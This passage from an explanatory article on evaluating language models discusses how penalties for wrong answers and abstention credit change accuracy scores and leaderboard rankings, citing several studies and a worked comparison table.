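| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four models, but it ranked second when a point was deducted for each error, because it had abstained on about a third of the questions. When the prompt stated this scoring rule, the other models abstained more and Claude ranked last again. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. With penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

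They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. With no stated rule, this raised right answers minus wrong answers for all four models but lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

When the instructions state a penalty for wrong answers, the score also depends on how well the model follows them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of four small open models on TriviaQA and PopQA. At t = 0.75, all 12 scored lower than a system that always abstains. When forced to answer, they got only 35% to 61% of questions right, so the low scores could come from missing knowledge as well as from bad decisions about when to answer.

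Further tests showed that the models mostly ignored the stated threshold. Adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt gave the probability that an answer was right.

Zong and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-5 mini. They offered it 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so it should have answered only when its answer was more than 70% likely to be right. But 41.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points should have restricted it to answers that were at least 99.4% likely to be right, but 42.5% were still wrong.

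The model responded more to the reward for abstaining. When an abstention earned 40 points, the error rate fell to 28.5%, though always abstaining would have been the best policy. A model can therefore rank its answers well but score poorly under a stated scoring rule because it doesn't calculate when abstaining would earn more points.

An external threshold can be adjusted to match the penalty for wrong answers, but it depends on calibrated probabilities. When *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* fitted those probabilities on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, the external threshold scored worse at t = 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

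### The evaluator's choice of price

The main objection to scores that set a penalty for wrong answers is that somebody has to choose the penalty, and the choice can decide which system ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues accept that how much an error matters depends on the setting and is partly subjective. Stating the penalty in a test removes the ambiguity, but they concede that real users rarely specify one.

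On a current leaderboard, the top model changes with the metric. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge scored as right answers minus wrong answers, weighted equally. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Artificial Analysis defines that rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, whereas the rate used above is the share among all questions.

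These figures imply that Fable 5.1, one of the two leading models, was wrong on 22% of questions. The other, Carbon, had a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | −20 | 40 |

Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon makes far fewer errors on the questions it can't answer. The leaderboard's penalty of 1 suits someone who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With the penalty of 4 from *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Fable 5.1 would score below a system that never answered.

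Evaluators also decide what counts as an abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests models that carry out tasks, and fails a model that rightly takes no action but doesn't explain why. When the paper gave half credit for this, the ranking of 17 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96). With full credit, the correlation fell to 0.81 and one model gained 24 percentage points. The same problem also arises in question answering when a model returns an empty answer.

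Scores that don't state a penalty for errors are open to the same objection, because they still imply one. Accuracy over all questions sets the penalty at zero, which few users of a medical or legal system would choose. When the penalty is stated, readers can at least disagree with it.

Readers can also apply their own penalty t if a paper reports the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers. If a model's answers don't depend on t, its utility falls linearly as t rises. The ranking of two such models therefore changes at most once, and the value of t where their lines cross shows which users should prefer each model. If a model is told the penalty and adjusts its answers, the evaluator has to test it again at every value of t.
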